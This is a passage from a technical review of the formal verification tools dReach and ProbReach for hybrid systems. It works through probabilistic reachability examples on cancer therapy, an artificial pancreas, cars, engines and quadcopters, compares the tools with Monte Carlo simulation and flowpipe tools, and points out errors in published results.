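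Liu also sketched a treatment model for radiation injury. One mode represents cell death, and the others represent living cells, either untreated or under a particular drug. When a molecular marker passes a threshold, the system jumps to the mode for the next drug. A path from the untreated mode through two drugs and back is a treatment plan, and the thresholds determine when to give each drug. Liu wants to use as few drugs as possible, and dReach suits this goal because it can try short paths before longer ones. In the paper, Liu gives no numerical results for this model and calls the prostate study a proof of concept. Liu and colleagues had estimated that testing their schedules might take years of clinical studies.

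## Random parameters: computing guaranteed probabilities with ProbReach

dReach can tell a doctor whether relapse is possible for some combination of growth rates within a range. If the rates vary between patients according to a known distribution, it is more useful to know how likely relapse is. ProbReach, which Shmarov and Zuliani built on top of dReach at Newcastle University, computes the probability that a hybrid system with random initial parameters reaches the unsafe set in k jumps.

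A random parameter takes its value at the start and keeps it for the whole trajectory. The probability is then an integral:

P = ∫ I(r) f(r) dr

Here f is the probability density of the parameter r, and I(r) is 1 if the system with that value reaches the unsafe set and 0 otherwise. The user supplies f as a formula, but finding I(r) means solving a reachability problem. ProbReach therefore integrates f over small intervals and separately uses the solver to find the intervals on which I is constant.

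### From classified intervals to a probability

In the earlier example, a patient's PSA starts at 10 and falls according to dv/dt = −pv, and the goal is a PSA of 5 or less within 30 days. Here, p is normally distributed, with mean 0.03 per day and standard deviation 0.005. The user asks for a probability interval no wider than ε.

A normally distributed parameter can take any real value, but dReach needs a bounded range for every variable. ProbReach therefore reserves a fraction t of the permitted width ε for the tails and looks for an interval [a, b] with less than tε of the probability outside it. This means the density's integral over [a, b] must exceed 1 − tε. The tool paper by Shmarov and Zuliani misprints this condition, requiring the integral to exceed (1 − t)ε. With ε = 0.01 and t = 0.1, an interval holding only 1 per cent of the distribution would pass, and the result would be almost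 worthless because it left out the other 99 per cent. Their theory paper gives the correct condition. In the example, the range from 0.01 to 0.05 leaves a probability of only 0.00006 outside, well below the permitted 0.001.

ProbReach then integrates the density with an interval version of Simpson's rule. If m is the midpoint of [a, b], the integral lies in

(b − a)/6 · (f(a) + 4f(m) + f(b)) − (b − a)⁵/2880 · F₄

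where F₄ is an interval containing every value of the fourth derivative of f on [a, b]. The ordinary rule omits the last term, which is its error. For p between 0.03 and 0.04, the density is 79.8 at the left end, 48.4 in the middle and 10.8 at the right end, so the first term is 0.4736. Including the error term gives an enclosure from 0.460 to 0.482, and the true value is 0.4772. If an enclosure is too wide, ProbReach halves the interval. Here one halving makes the combined enclosure less than 0.001 wide.

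Next, ProbReach tests each interval with the query and its complement. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the probability of reaching the goal. If every value in the interval reaches the goal, it adds the interval's probability to the lower bound. If no value does, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound. It halves the undecided intervals and tests them again.

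| Round | Range of p | Probability | Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.0227 | never reaches | 0 | 0.9773 |
| 1 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.4772 | undecided | 0 | 0.9773 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.4772 | always reaches | 0.4772 | 0.9773 |
| 1 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.0227 | always reaches | 0.5000 | 0.9773 |
| 2 | 0.02 to 0.025 | 0.1359 | undecided | 0.5000 | 0.9773 |
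| 2 | 0.025 to 0.03 | 0.3413 | always reaches | 0.8413 | 0.9773 |

After two rounds, the bounds on the probability are 0.8413 and 0.9773. The exact probability is 0.916, because reaching the goal requires p to be at least 0.0231. After six rounds, the bounds are less than 0.01 apart.

The bounds are correct at every stage, so a user can stop early and still have a valid interval. A false alarm from the solver only causes another split.

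Because the upper bound starts at 1, it already counts the tails as reaching the goal. The published pseudocode adds the tails' probability again at the end, so the interval is slightly wider than necessary but still correct.

### Rare events and the cost of simulation

The usual alternative is the Monte Carlo method, which draws many random parameter values, simulates the system with each one and counts how often it reaches the goal. Shmarov and Zuliani compared the two methods on a thermostat that waits 0.1 time units before each switch between heating and cooling. The starting temperature is normally distributed with mean 30 and standard deviation 1. The goal is a temperature between 19.9 and 20.1 at time 1.7, with the heater on, after six jumps. If the temperature keeps moving in the same direction during each delay, a hand calculation shows that the system reaches the goal only from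 starting temperatures between about 24.3 and 24.8, more than five standard deviations below the mean.

| | ProbReach | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 9.44 × 10⁻⁸ to 9.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 5.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Width | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Confidence | certain | 99.999% |
| Processor time | 268 s | 33,015 s |

The lower bound is above zero, so this run cannot have used a complement with the misplaced "or" of the published thermostat file.

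The number of simulations comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. If p is the true probability, the share of successes in N independent simulations differs from p by ζ or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Nζ²). Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the desired confidence, and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2ζ²)

Shmarov and Zuliani's formula for the number of simulations has 1 instead of 2 inside the logarithm, so it covers errors in only one direction. With ζ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and c = 0.99999, it gives 230 billion simulations, and correcting it adds about 6 per cent.

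N grows with 1/ζ², so each further decimal digit requires 100 times as many simulations. An interval of width 10⁻⁹ would need 2.3 × 10¹⁹ simulations, or about 100,000 years of processor time at the measured speed. ProbReach needs much less extra computation for each digit. In the thermostat, only the intervals around 24.3 and 24.8 stay undecided, so three or four more rounds of halving make the result ten times as precise. For a ball that bounces on a sprung platform, ProbReach took 70 seconds with ε at 10⁻² and 8,332 seconds with ε at 10⁻⁹, which is 119 times as long for seven more digits. By the Hoeffding formula, the same gain would require 10¹⁴ times as many simulations.

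This comparison, however, makes ProbReach's advantage look much larger than it is, because the Hoeffding bound has to hold for every p, including values near one half, where the results vary most. The thermostat simulations produced 21,732 successes. With that count, the standard interval based on the normal distribution would extend about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ either side of the estimate, roughly 900 times narrower than the interval in the table. Matching ProbReach's width would then take about 50 times as many simulations, or 19 days of processor time, so ProbReach still has a large advantage.

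The standard interval can be unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1 and there are few successes or failures. Vasileva and Zuliani (2018), in *An evaluation of estimation techniques for probabilistic reachability*, compared it with several alternatives. One of these is the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose probability of containing p is never below the stated confidence level.

Monte Carlo was faster than ProbReach on a model of insulin and glucose with eight differential equations. In the model, a patient eats a meal, and an insulin pump speeds up when blood glucose reaches 10. The goal is to compute the probability that glucose returns to normal within the next 60 minutes, and the only random parameter is the starting value of one of the variables for insulin's effects. With ε at 0.01, ProbReach needed 2,805,634 seconds of processor time, about 32 days, while Monte Carlo took 58,069 seconds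 for an interval of about the same width. Computing a validated enclosure for eight equations takes far more computation than simulating them, so at this precision ProbReach was slower even with only one random parameter.

Shmarov and Zuliani argue that ProbReach becomes faster than simulation at higher precision. ProbReach took only 25 per cent longer to narrow its interval to [0.999657, 0.999712], whereas simulation would need 1.4 billion runs at 99.9 per cent confidence under the Hoeffding formula. But failures are so rare in this model that the standard confidence interval would need only about 1.3 million runs, which would take nine days, compared with 40 for ProbReach. Simulation is probably still faster here, provided the user accepts a small chance of error and trusts an ordinary equation solver.

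### Parameters without a known distribution

Sometimes a user knows the range of a parameter but not how likely each value is. Such a nondeterministic parameter turns the single probability into a range. Suppose the patient's PSA could start anywhere between 9 and 11. The probability of reaching 5 within 30 days is 0.981 if PSA starts at 9 and 0.771 if it starts at 11. For p between 0.0196 and 0.0263, the outcome depends on the starting PSA, so these values remain undecided however often ProbReach splits them. The user can no longer demand an interval of a given width, and the algorithm stops when the undecided pieces are small enough.

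The algorithm in the theory paper by Shmarov and Zuliani returns an interval that contains every possible probability, but this interval can be much too wide. Suppose r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, z is an unknown number in the same range, and the system is unsafe if r and z differ by less than 0.1. For any fixed z, the probability of being unsafe is between 0.1 and 0.2. But every r is unsafe for some z and safe for another, so the algorithm cannot decide any interval of r and returns the interval from 0 to 1. Later versions of ProbReach also split the range of z and return a separate probability interval for each piece.

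The extra parameter adds a lot of computing time even when the resulting interval is narrow. For the prostate cancer model with a random growth rate for the resistant cells, the computation took 737 seconds. When the growth rate of the sensitive cells could also take any value between 0.0197 and 0.0204, the computation took 89,925 seconds and the interval was three times as wide.

### Sampling instead of splitting

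With several parameters, the intervals become boxes, and halving a box in every direction produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes for n parameters, or 32 for five parameters. In lecture slides on ProbReach, Shmarov and Zuliani describe the complexity of the guaranteed method as exponential in the number of parameters and that of sampling as constant.

*SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) describes the sampling tool that Islam and colleagues later used for alternans. SReach runs dReach on sampled parameter values and counts the delta-sat answers until a statistical test shows that the sample is large enough. It also handles jumps with random outcomes by representing them as additional random parameters. Unlike a simulation, each dReach run covers every trajectory possible for the sampled values.

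A delta-sat answer can be a false alarm, although Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that each run correctly decides whether the system reaches the unsafe region. False alarms raise the estimated probability of reaching a region, which is cautious if the region is unsafe but optimistic if it is a goal. Their estimates of the probability that hormone therapy prevents a relapse may therefore be too high. With six random parameters, they got 0.496 for PSA thresholds of 5 and 10, and 0.996 for thresholds of 10 and 15.

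The first estimate needed 16,584 samples and the second only 240. SReach used a Bayesian method that stops early when the samples give the same result, and all 240 samples in the second estimate gave delta-sat. The Hoeffding formula does not account for this saving.

Wang and colleagues also modelled bacteria killed by a light-activated protein, and estimated that the probability of paths through one of the model's modes was close to 0. They raised the probability of entering that mode, still got estimates close to 0, and concluded that the model could never enter it. The samples make this likely, but proving it would have required an unsat answer with the random parameters treated as unknowns.

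ProbReach later gained its own sampling method, which avoids the bias from false alarms by keeping two counts. Vasileva and Zuliani explain that one count includes only the samples for which the solver has proved that the system reaches the goal, and the other includes all samples except those for which it has proved that the system does not. The number of samples that actually reach the goal lies between the two counts. According to Shmarov's *Probabilistic Bounded Reachability for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2018), the guaranteed method returns an interval that certainly contains the probability, while the statistical method returns one that contains it with a chosen confidence but handles difficult models better.

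### Controllers for an artificial pancreas

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. An artificial pancreas measures their blood glucose and adjusts an insulin pump automatically. Too little insulin leaves glucose high after a meal, and too much can make it dangerously low. In *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues (2017) used both of ProbReach's methods to design and check the controller that adjusts the pump.

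A PID controller computes its output u from the error e, the difference between the target and the measured value:

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·de/dt

The three constants, or gains, determine how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the rate of change. The automaton combines this controller with eight differential equations for the patient and has one mode for each of three meals. The meals average 40, 90 and 60 grams of carbohydrate. Their sizes and the two waiting times between them are random, while the gains are nondeterministic parameters. Glucose is unsafe below 4 or above 16 mmol/L.

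ProbReach's statistical method searched for the gains by trying random values, keeping the best ones and concentrating later samples around them, so it may have missed better gains. With the gains fixed, the guaranteed method looked for the largest first meal that keeps glucose safe for 12 hours.

| Controller | Probability of a violation (99% confidence) | Largest safe first meal |
|---|---|---|
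| Constant insulin only | 0.973 to 1 | 69.4 g |
| PID, safety only | 0.196 to 0.246 | 88.1 g |
| PID, loose performance limits | 0.313 to 0.363 | 87.6 g |
| PID, medium performance limits | 0.651 to 0.701 | 88.2 g |
| PID, strict performance limits | 0.971 to 1 | 88.2 g |

The probabilities in the last rows are high because a violation for these controllers includes exceeding a limit on the accumulated error, and every simulated day exceeded the strictest limit. These high probabilities do not mean that the controllers are dangerous. In 1,000 simulated days, each of the four PID controllers left the safe glucose range on only 17 to 22 per cent of days, and for at most 0.45 per cent of the time on average.

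The limits on meal size are the stronger result because they rest on unsat answers. For the second controller in the table, ProbReach proved that glucose stays in the safe range after any first meal of up to 88 grams. Shmarov and colleagues use this limit to explain why the controllers sometimes fail after the second meal, which averages 90 grams. This can only be part of the explanation, because more than half of the second meals exceed 88 grams but only about a fifth of the days become unsafe. The limit applies to a patient who starts from a steady state, whereas by the second meal the controller has already been delivering extra insulin.

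The model gives the controller continuous, exact glucose readings. A real device takes readings at intervals and holds its output constant between them. Each reading adds a jump to the automaton, which Shmarov and colleagues considered impractical for dReach-style analysis over any substantial period.

Two years later, *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) addressed such a controller. It reads a noisy sensor every five minutes for 24 hours, giving 288 readings, each with its own random error. Those are too many dimensions for splitting boxes, and the paper calls a fully formal approach infeasible. Instead, it finds candidate gains with a fast search that uses a standard equation solver, then checks them with ProbReach's statistical method, which uses validated enclosures.

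The target was a 95 per cent probability that glucose stays between 4 and 16 mmol/L and ends the day close to its set value. For the best controller, ProbReach returned an interval from 0.942 to 0.992 at 99 per cent confidence, so it could not confirm that the controller met the target. The reason may be the width of the interval rather than the controller. With a fixed width of 0.05, a controller passes only if the middle of its interval is at least 0.975, and the middle of this one was 0.967. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval and might have shown whether the controller meets the target.

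## Vehicles and engines: control models before neural networks

Quadcopters, cars and engines, like an artificial pancreas, use control loops, in which a controller measures a physical system and acts on it. Researchers analysed a quadcopter with dReach and a car collision with ProbReach. For a network of water pumps, they wrote formulas directly for dReal instead of using dReach. The first verification of a Toyota engine model used a different tool. dReach's input language could not express a set of problems about self-driving cars.

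### A quadcopter with full rotational dynamics

A quadcopter steers by changing the speeds of its four rotors. Gao and colleagues modelled its position, its velocity, its three angles (roll φ, pitch θ and yaw ψ) and its rates of rotation about three axes. One of the twelve equations they print is

dω_x/dt = L·k·(ω₁² − ω₃²)/I_xx − (I_yy − I_zz)·ω_y·ω_z/I_xx

Here ω₁ and ω₃ are the speeds of two opposite rotors, L is the length of the arm, k is a thrust constant, and each I is a moment of inertia. The first term comes from the torque the two rotors produce. The second term couples the rotation about one axis to the rotations about the other two.

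The equations for the angles contain long trigonometric fractions. One of them simplifies to sin φ tan θ, which grows without limit as the pitch approaches 90 degrees. The model therefore satisfies the Lipschitz condition only if the declared ranges keep the pitch away from 90 degrees. The unsimplified fraction also divides by cos φ, so interval arithmetic gives no useful bound on a box that includes a roll of 90 degrees, even though the simplified form stays finite there.

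| Depth | Modes | Equations | Variables | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 34 | 89 | delta-sat | 2.4 s |
| 2 | 2 | 34 | 125 | delta-sat | 5.0 s |
| 3 | 4 | 68 | 161 | delta-sat | 13.8 s |
| 3 | 4 | 68 | 161 | unsat | 2.8 s |

Delta was 0.01 in all four runs. Each mode has 17 equations, so the number of equations doubles with the number of modes. The five equations the paper does not print are presumably for the rotor speeds and a clock.

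Gao and colleagues say only that they used the model to solve control problems by answering reachability questions. They give the starting states and goals only in the model files, so readers cannot tell from the times how demanding the manoeuvres were. In a control problem, the goal is usually a state that the designer wants to reach. A delta-sat answer then gives a candidate manoeuvre. Like the witness schedules for cancer therapy, it still needs checking in the original model.

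The printed equations also contain sign errors. In the equation for vertical velocity, gravity and rotor thrust have the same sign, so the rotors of a level quadcopter would push it towards the ground. The coupling term above should have a plus sign. If the model files contained the same errors, the unsat answer might apply only to a model of a quadcopter that cannot fly.

### Two cars and a two-second gap

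Shmarov and Zuliani used ProbReach to study a car that overtakes another and then brakes. Both cars start at 11.12 m/s (40 km/h), with Car 2 ahead by two seconds' travel, or 22.24 metres. The automaton has five modes:

1. Car 1 changes lane and accelerates at 3 m/s².
2. Car 1 holds its top speed of 16.67 m/s until it is 22.24 metres ahead of Car 2.
3. Car 1 returns to the lane and brakes at 4 m/s², while the driver of Car 2 takes one second to react.
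4. Car 2 brakes as well.
5. Car 1 has stopped, and Car 2 is still braking.

The model has no nondeterministic parameters. Its only random parameter is Car 2's deceleration, which is normally distributed with mean 1.35 m/s² and standard deviation 0.1 m/s². After 1,869 seconds of processor time, ProbReach returned an interval from 0.5064 to 0.5072, which Shmarov and Zuliani present as the probability of a collision.

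This result can be checked by hand. Car 1 needs 16.67²/8 = 34.74 metres to stop, so it stops 56.98 metres ahead of where Car 2 was when Car 1 began braking. Car 2 covers 11.12 metres before its driver reacts and another 11.12²/(2a) metres while braking with deceleration a. Car 2 stops in time if a is above 1.3483 m/s², which has a probability of 0.5068.

The published interval therefore matches the probability that the cars do not collide. The probability of a collision is 0.4932. The invariants may explain the mix-up, because in Modes 3 to 5 they require Car 1 to stay ahead of Car 2. A trajectory on which Car 2 stops in Mode 5 therefore has no collision.

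Shmarov and Zuliani also ran 92,104 simulations, which took 32,201 seconds and gave an interval from 0.4966 to 0.5066. This interval covers only part of ProbReach's result, although they write that all their simulation intervals cover ProbReach's results. The simulations' estimate, 0.5016, is about three standard errors below the exact value. An error of 4 centimetres in the simulated stopping distances would explain the difference. The hand calculation agrees with ProbReach, so the error is probably in the simulation.

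The interval greatly understates the uncertainty in the model. If the mean deceleration were 1.45 m/s² instead of 1.35, the probability of stopping in time would rise from 0.51 to about 0.85.

### Self-driving rules that dReach cannot express

The probability is close to one half because the gap is almost exactly the smallest safe one. A formula for that distance belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. The rules are meant to ensure that a self-driving car is never to blame for an accident. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated them in precise logical form. A car at speed v that follows a car at speed w must keep a distance of at least

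ρv + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is its weakest permitted braking and B is the front car's strongest braking. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car may travel, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. For Car 2, with no acceleration and braking at 1.35 m/s², the formula gives 22.18 metres, 6 centimetres less than the gap in the model. If Car 2 could still be accelerating at 3 m/s² during the response time, it would need 51.7 metres.

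One reason to prove such rules is that testing takes so long. Roohi and colleagues cite a calculation that supporting a claim of one death per billion hours of driving takes a billion hours of data. A thousand people driving day and night would need 114 years to collect it, and they would have to start again after any change to the software.

Roohi and colleagues pose five problems about the rules. Two ask whether cars that follow them can crash, first with exact positions and then with small errors. Two more ask whether cars can follow the rules at all, again with and without errors. The last asks whether every accident has at least one responsible party. Roohi and colleagues ran no tool on these problems, because none of the nine they examined could express them. dReach can handle the nonlinear dynamics, but they list five obstacles:

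- The rules only limit a car's acceleration, so its speed follows a differential inclusion, which gives a range of permitted rates instead of one equation.
- Each car acts on delayed observations, and what a car must do depends on when the danger began.
- Positions and speeds have no upper limit.
- The time span and the number of jumps have no limit either.
- The robust versions of the problems consider all trajectories within a given distance of a permitted one, whereas delta loosens the formula.

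A narrower question could avoid most of these obstacles. A user could limit the length of the road and the duration, keep each car's acceleration constant between jumps, and use extra variables to store the last observation and when the danger began. dReach could then search for a crash between two cars, but a "safe" answer would cover only drivers who change their acceleration a few times. In *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam also start from individual driving scenarios, which they describe formally to build a safety case.

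Writing the rules down exactly exposed a problem, even without a tool. The original distance formula allows for a reaction delay but assumes each car knows the others' speeds instantly. Roohi and colleagues argue informally that cars would crash if they applied the formula to delayed observations. They did not know how to repair the rule, and hoped that a tool would one day check any proposed repair.

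### Toyota's engine controller

In 2014, engineers at Toyota published models of an engine and its controller as challenge problems for verification. The controller must keep the air-fuel ratio near a target because the ratio affects emissions, fuel consumption and torque. *PWA Approximations for a Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark* (Deshmukh et al.) describes the engine model as having two state variables, the intake manifold pressure p and the measured air-fuel ratio λ. Its external inputs are the driver's throttle angle and the engine speed.

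The controller cannot measure directly how much air enters the cylinders, so it works with an estimated pressure q. In simplified notation, its fuel command in normal operation is

F = (1 + i + c·e)·A(q)/r, with di/dt = d·e

where e is the deviation of the measured ratio from the target r, i is the accumulated deviation, c and d are constants, and A(q) is a quadratic estimate of the air flow. Apart from the air estimate, this is the artificial pancreas's PID controller without the derivative term. The equation for λ contains F², which makes it a polynomial of degree six in i, λ and q.

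*Meeting a Powertrain Verification Challenge* reports what Duggirala, Fan and colleagues believe is the first verification of a model from this set. They used C2E2, which simulates a trajectory with guaranteed error bounds and widens it using a bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate. Their automaton has four modes: startup, normal, power and sensor failure. Flow*, a tool designed for polynomial hybrid automata, could not verify it. They report no attempt with dReach.

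| Required air-fuel ratio | Mode | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 20% of target | startup | proved | 10 min 21 s |
| within 2% of target | startup | violated | 24 s |
| within 5% of target | normal | proved | 10 min 28 s |
| within 2%, from 1 to 4 time units after the throttle opens | normal | proved | 10 min 15 s |
| within 20% of target | power | proved | 11 min 12 s |
| within 10% of target | power | violated | 43 s |

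The proofs hold for only two sets of driver behaviour, because C2E2 required fixed rules for when the throttle changes. A dReach formula could treat the throttle angles and the times when they change as unknowns, so an unsat answer would cover all driver behaviour within the declared ranges. The model also meets the conditions of the decidability theorem if every variable has a range. However, the theorem does not guarantee that dReal would finish in a reasonable time, and the failure of Flow* suggests that these equations are hard to enclose.

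Toyota's more detailed models also contain look-up tables and delay differential equations, in which the rate of change depends on past states. dReach's flows depend only on the current state, so these models do not fit its input format. In *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark* (2017), Roohi, Wang and colleagues simulated the code generated from the most complicated model. Their result is a statistical conclusion, not a proof, and covers at least 98 per cent of the possible initial operating conditions.

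dReach does not directly accept requirements like those for the engine, where a quantity must stay within limits for a certain period after a certain event. Duggirala and colleagues added a timer to turn such requirements into ordinary safety questions, and a dReach user could do the same. In *STLmc*, Yu, Lee and Bae later presented a model checker that accepts these requirements directly. Like dReach, it uses SMT solving, and it guarantees correctness up to a bound and a robustness threshold.

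### Pumps that read their sensors periodically

dReach accepted only a single automaton, so Bae and colleagues wrote their formulas for connected water tanks in dReal's own language. The paper contains no vehicles, but its pumps work like many digital controllers. After every period T, each pump's controller reads the water level in its tank. It turns the pump on if the level is below a lower threshold, turns it off if the level is above an upper one, and otherwise changes nothing. Since the pump cannot react between readings, the safety requirement allows the level to overshoot either threshold by a margin ε.

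Each reading is a jump, as in the digital insulin controller, so the depth determines how many control periods the analysis covers. At depth 3, it covers only four.

The modular encoding, which describes each tank separately, solved the two-tank problem about 2,800 times as fast as the standard encoding. Formula size can explain little of this speedup, because with two pumps of two modes each, adding the mode counts gives four and so does multiplying them. More of the speedup probably came from the new solving algorithm that Bae and colleagues developed for the modular formulas. At the time, the modular encoding could not express invariants. This matters little for the tanks, whose only invariant keeps a steadily rising timer between 0 and T, but would matter for most vehicle models.

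In *Modular SMT-Based Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, Bae and Gao developed the approach further for components that influence each other continuously as well as through jumps. *Verse* (2026) is also about several interacting hybrid systems, or agents.

### The size of a learned controller

A neural control loop has much in common with these models. Its controller usually reads the state once per control period and holds its output in between, as the pumps do. Its actuators saturate, or stop responding at a limit, as Car 1 does at its top speed. The physical system may also switch between modes, as the engine does.

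The controllers in these models are small. Each pump compares one number with two thresholds, and the engine's fuel command is a short polynomial. A modest neural network with four inputs, two layers of 20 tanh units and one output has 500 weights, excluding biases. Every unit in the second layer depends on all 20 in the first. If the network computes a new output ten times a second, a formula covering five seconds contains 50 copies of the network, with 2,000 tanh terms in all. If the network acts continuously, its 40 tanh terms enter the differential equations, and CAPD has to enclose them at every integration step.

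Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds when many terms depend on the same variables. Suppose one unit computes tanh(x), another computes tanh(−x), and the controller adds them. The sum is always zero, but for x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds each term separately by ±0.76 and their sum by ±1.52. Splitting the range of x in half tightens the bound on the sum to ±0.76, but splitting the ranges of four inputs in half produces 16 boxes to check.

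## dReach compared with tools that compute reachable sets

dReach searches for one bad trajectory. The mainstream approach, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is to compute a flowpipe, a chain of sets that together contain every state the system can reach. They report that Flow*, a flowpipe tool, tightly encloses the solutions of the three-equation system that dReach could not finish because the enclosures from its integrator, CAPD, blew up. With each variable measured from the point where the system is at rest, the equations are:

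- dx/dt = −9x − 7y + z + 0.2xy + 0.1yz + 0.1xz + 0.5z²
- dy/dt = 6x + 4y + z
- dz/dt = 3x + 2y − 2.5z

There are only three variables, no jumps and no functions more complicated than a square, so the quadcopter looks much harder on paper.

### Why the enclosures grow

Near the rest point, the quadratic terms hardly matter, and solutions spiral inwards, circling it once every 4.1 time units. In the long run, a small set of starting points shrinks by about 60 per cent per time unit.

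A box around the set can still grow. Maler (2014) points out in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that a rotated box is generally no longer upright. Enclosing it in a new upright box causes the wrapping effect, which doubled the area of the box around the rotating square at every eighth of a turn.

Taking shorter steps does not solve this problem. If a tool redrew an axis-aligned box around the three-variable system's states after every tiny step, the box would eventually widen about 1,200-fold per time unit. The terms −9x and −7y largely cancel along the slow inward spiral, but a box loses this cancellation because it lets x and y vary independently.

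CAPD stores tilted sets, which should prevent most of this growth near the rest point. Gao and colleagues do not say why it failed, and they do not give the starting set or the time span. Wrapping is the likely cause. The quadratic terms may also have contributed, because dReal begins with the whole declared range of each variable and a tilted box cannot follow a set that bends. Far enough from the rest point, the quadratic terms send the true solutions to infinity in finite time, so no enclosure exists. A fair test would give both tools the same small starting set.

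### Polynomials with an error interval

Flow* stores sets as Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the unknown starting values plus an interval that covers the error.

Suppose x starts at an unknown value a between 1 and 2 and follows dx/dt = −x for 0.1 time units. The tool proposes the polynomial

P = a(1 − t + t²/2)

and guesses that the true solution stays within 0.001 of it. To test the guess, it inserts P plus an unknown error e(t) into the differential equation and integrates:

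a − ∫(P + e) dt = P − at³/6 − ∫ e dt

The term at³/6 is at most 0.00034, and the integral of e is at most 0.0001 in size. The new error therefore lies between −0.00044 and 0.0001, which is inside the guessed interval and proves the guess correct. Maler calls the integration step the Picard operator.

At the end of the step, x is 0.905a plus a small error. The next step continues from this formula, so the end state is still expressed in terms of the starting state. For the rotating square, with starting values a and b, an eighth of a turn gives x = 0.707a − 0.707b and y = 0.707a + 0.707b. After eight steps, the polynomials are x = a and y = b again. Wrapping now affects only the error intervals, which start out tiny.

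Tilted boxes can also follow a rotation, but Taylor models can follow bending as well. For example, the points (a, a² + b), with a between −1 and 1 and b between −0.1 and 0.1, form a thin curved strip that the polynomials a and a² + b describe exactly. Any convex shape that contains the strip, such as a tilted box, has more than four times its area.

The same bookkeeping gives a tighter bound on the sum tanh(x) + tanh(−x) for x between −1 and 1, which interval arithmetic bounds by ±1.52. On this range, tanh(x) equals x − x³/3 to within 0.095. The polynomials for the two terms cancel, so only the two errors remain, and they add up to at most ±0.19.

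The drawback is the size of the polynomials. A polynomial of degree five has up to 56 terms in three variables but up to 6,188 in twelve, and the tool needs one polynomial for each state variable. Methods for linear systems need much less computation. Maler describes an algorithm that computed 1,000 steps of linear systems with 200 variables within two minutes. In 2014, Maler still described methods for nonlinear systems as exploratory.

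### Searching for one trajectory or following all of them

*Techniques and Tools for Hybrid Systems Reachability Analysis* (Schupp, Nellen and Ábrahám, 2017) sorts tools by method. It groups dReach with iSAT-ODE as solver-based tools, and Flow* with CORA and SpaceEx as flowpipe tools. C2E2, which verified Toyota's engine model, is among the tools that use rigorous simulations.

A flowpipe tool keeps a queue of sets. It takes one set, computes everything reachable from it by a flow and a jump, adds the results to the queue and continues until it reaches its bounds. The two strategies differ in several ways:

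| | dReach | Flowpipe tool |
|---|---|---|
| Works on | boxes of possible values for one trajectory | sets that contain all trajectories |
| Use of the unsafe set | prunes backwards from it | checks the computed sets for overlap |
| Time of a jump | one unknown in the formula | every time slice that meets the guard |
| If nothing reaches the unsafe set | "safe" | safe |
| If something may reach it | "delta-unsafe", with a witness | overlap, which may come from the enclosure |

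Jumps are particularly difficult to handle with flowpipes. Henzinger's thermostat, cooling from 20 degrees, may switch its heater on at any time between about 0.51 and 1.05. If a tool divides time into slices of 0.05, twelve slices intersect the guard, and each can start a separate computation with the heater on. In each of those computations, about eight slices intersect the next guard, so two jumps produce roughly a hundred sets.

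Merging the slices limits the number of runs but can add states that the system never reaches. If the thermostat also has a clock, a single box around the twelve slices includes a temperature of 18 degrees at time 0.51, although the room takes twice as long to cool that far. Maler notes that the number of runs can still grow exponentially if a mode has several outgoing jumps. dReach doesn't need to merge slices, because the duration t₀ is another variable whose range the solver can split when necessary.

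Kong and colleagues argue for dReach on the grounds that it looks for a concrete counterexample and never has to store the full set of reachable states, which can become unmanageably large. They compare this to digital circuit verification, where SAT-based tools avoid explicitly representing all reachable states. They also argue that the SAT solver overcomes the difficulty of complex mode changes.

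A simulation follows one starting point and one sequence of disturbances, and no one can run every possible simulation. Maler argues for flowpipes because they have the same effect as exhaustive simulation, covering at each step every state that any permitted disturbance could produce. Flowpipe computation lets disturbances vary freely within their range, whereas dReach's formula is reliable for nondeterministic flows only if the invariants are strictly imposed. A user can also check one flowpipe against many unsafe sets, while dReach must solve a new formula for each.

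Kong and colleagues' argument is strongest when a counterexample exists. To return "safe", dReach still has to eliminate every box for every possible sequence of modes, though the unsafe set may let it discard many of them early. dReach has an advantage when the result is not "safe", because "delta-unsafe" limits the error to a delta that the user chose. When a flowpipe overlaps the unsafe set, the enclosure may be too wide, and the user cannot tell from the overlap alone how much too wide it is.

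### A flowpipe tool inside the solver

In response to their failed example, Gao and colleagues write that any tool for computing reachable sets could replace CAPD. Kong and colleagues go further and write that all such tools can easily be plugged in. This is right in principle, because a flowpipe can provide the enclosures that pruning needs.

However, the combination would lose some of the benefits of Taylor models. Branch and prune stores an interval for each variable, so after every flow it would reduce the Taylor model to a box and discard the dependence on the starting values. Suppose a digital controller takes a reading after every eighth of a turn of the rotating square. Each reading is a jump, so the solver draws a new upright box, and the area doubles at each reading even if every flow in between has a perfect enclosure. Splitting the boxes can undo this growth, but it takes time.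 To avoid the growth, the solver would have to pass the polynomials from one step to the next.

### Published comparisons

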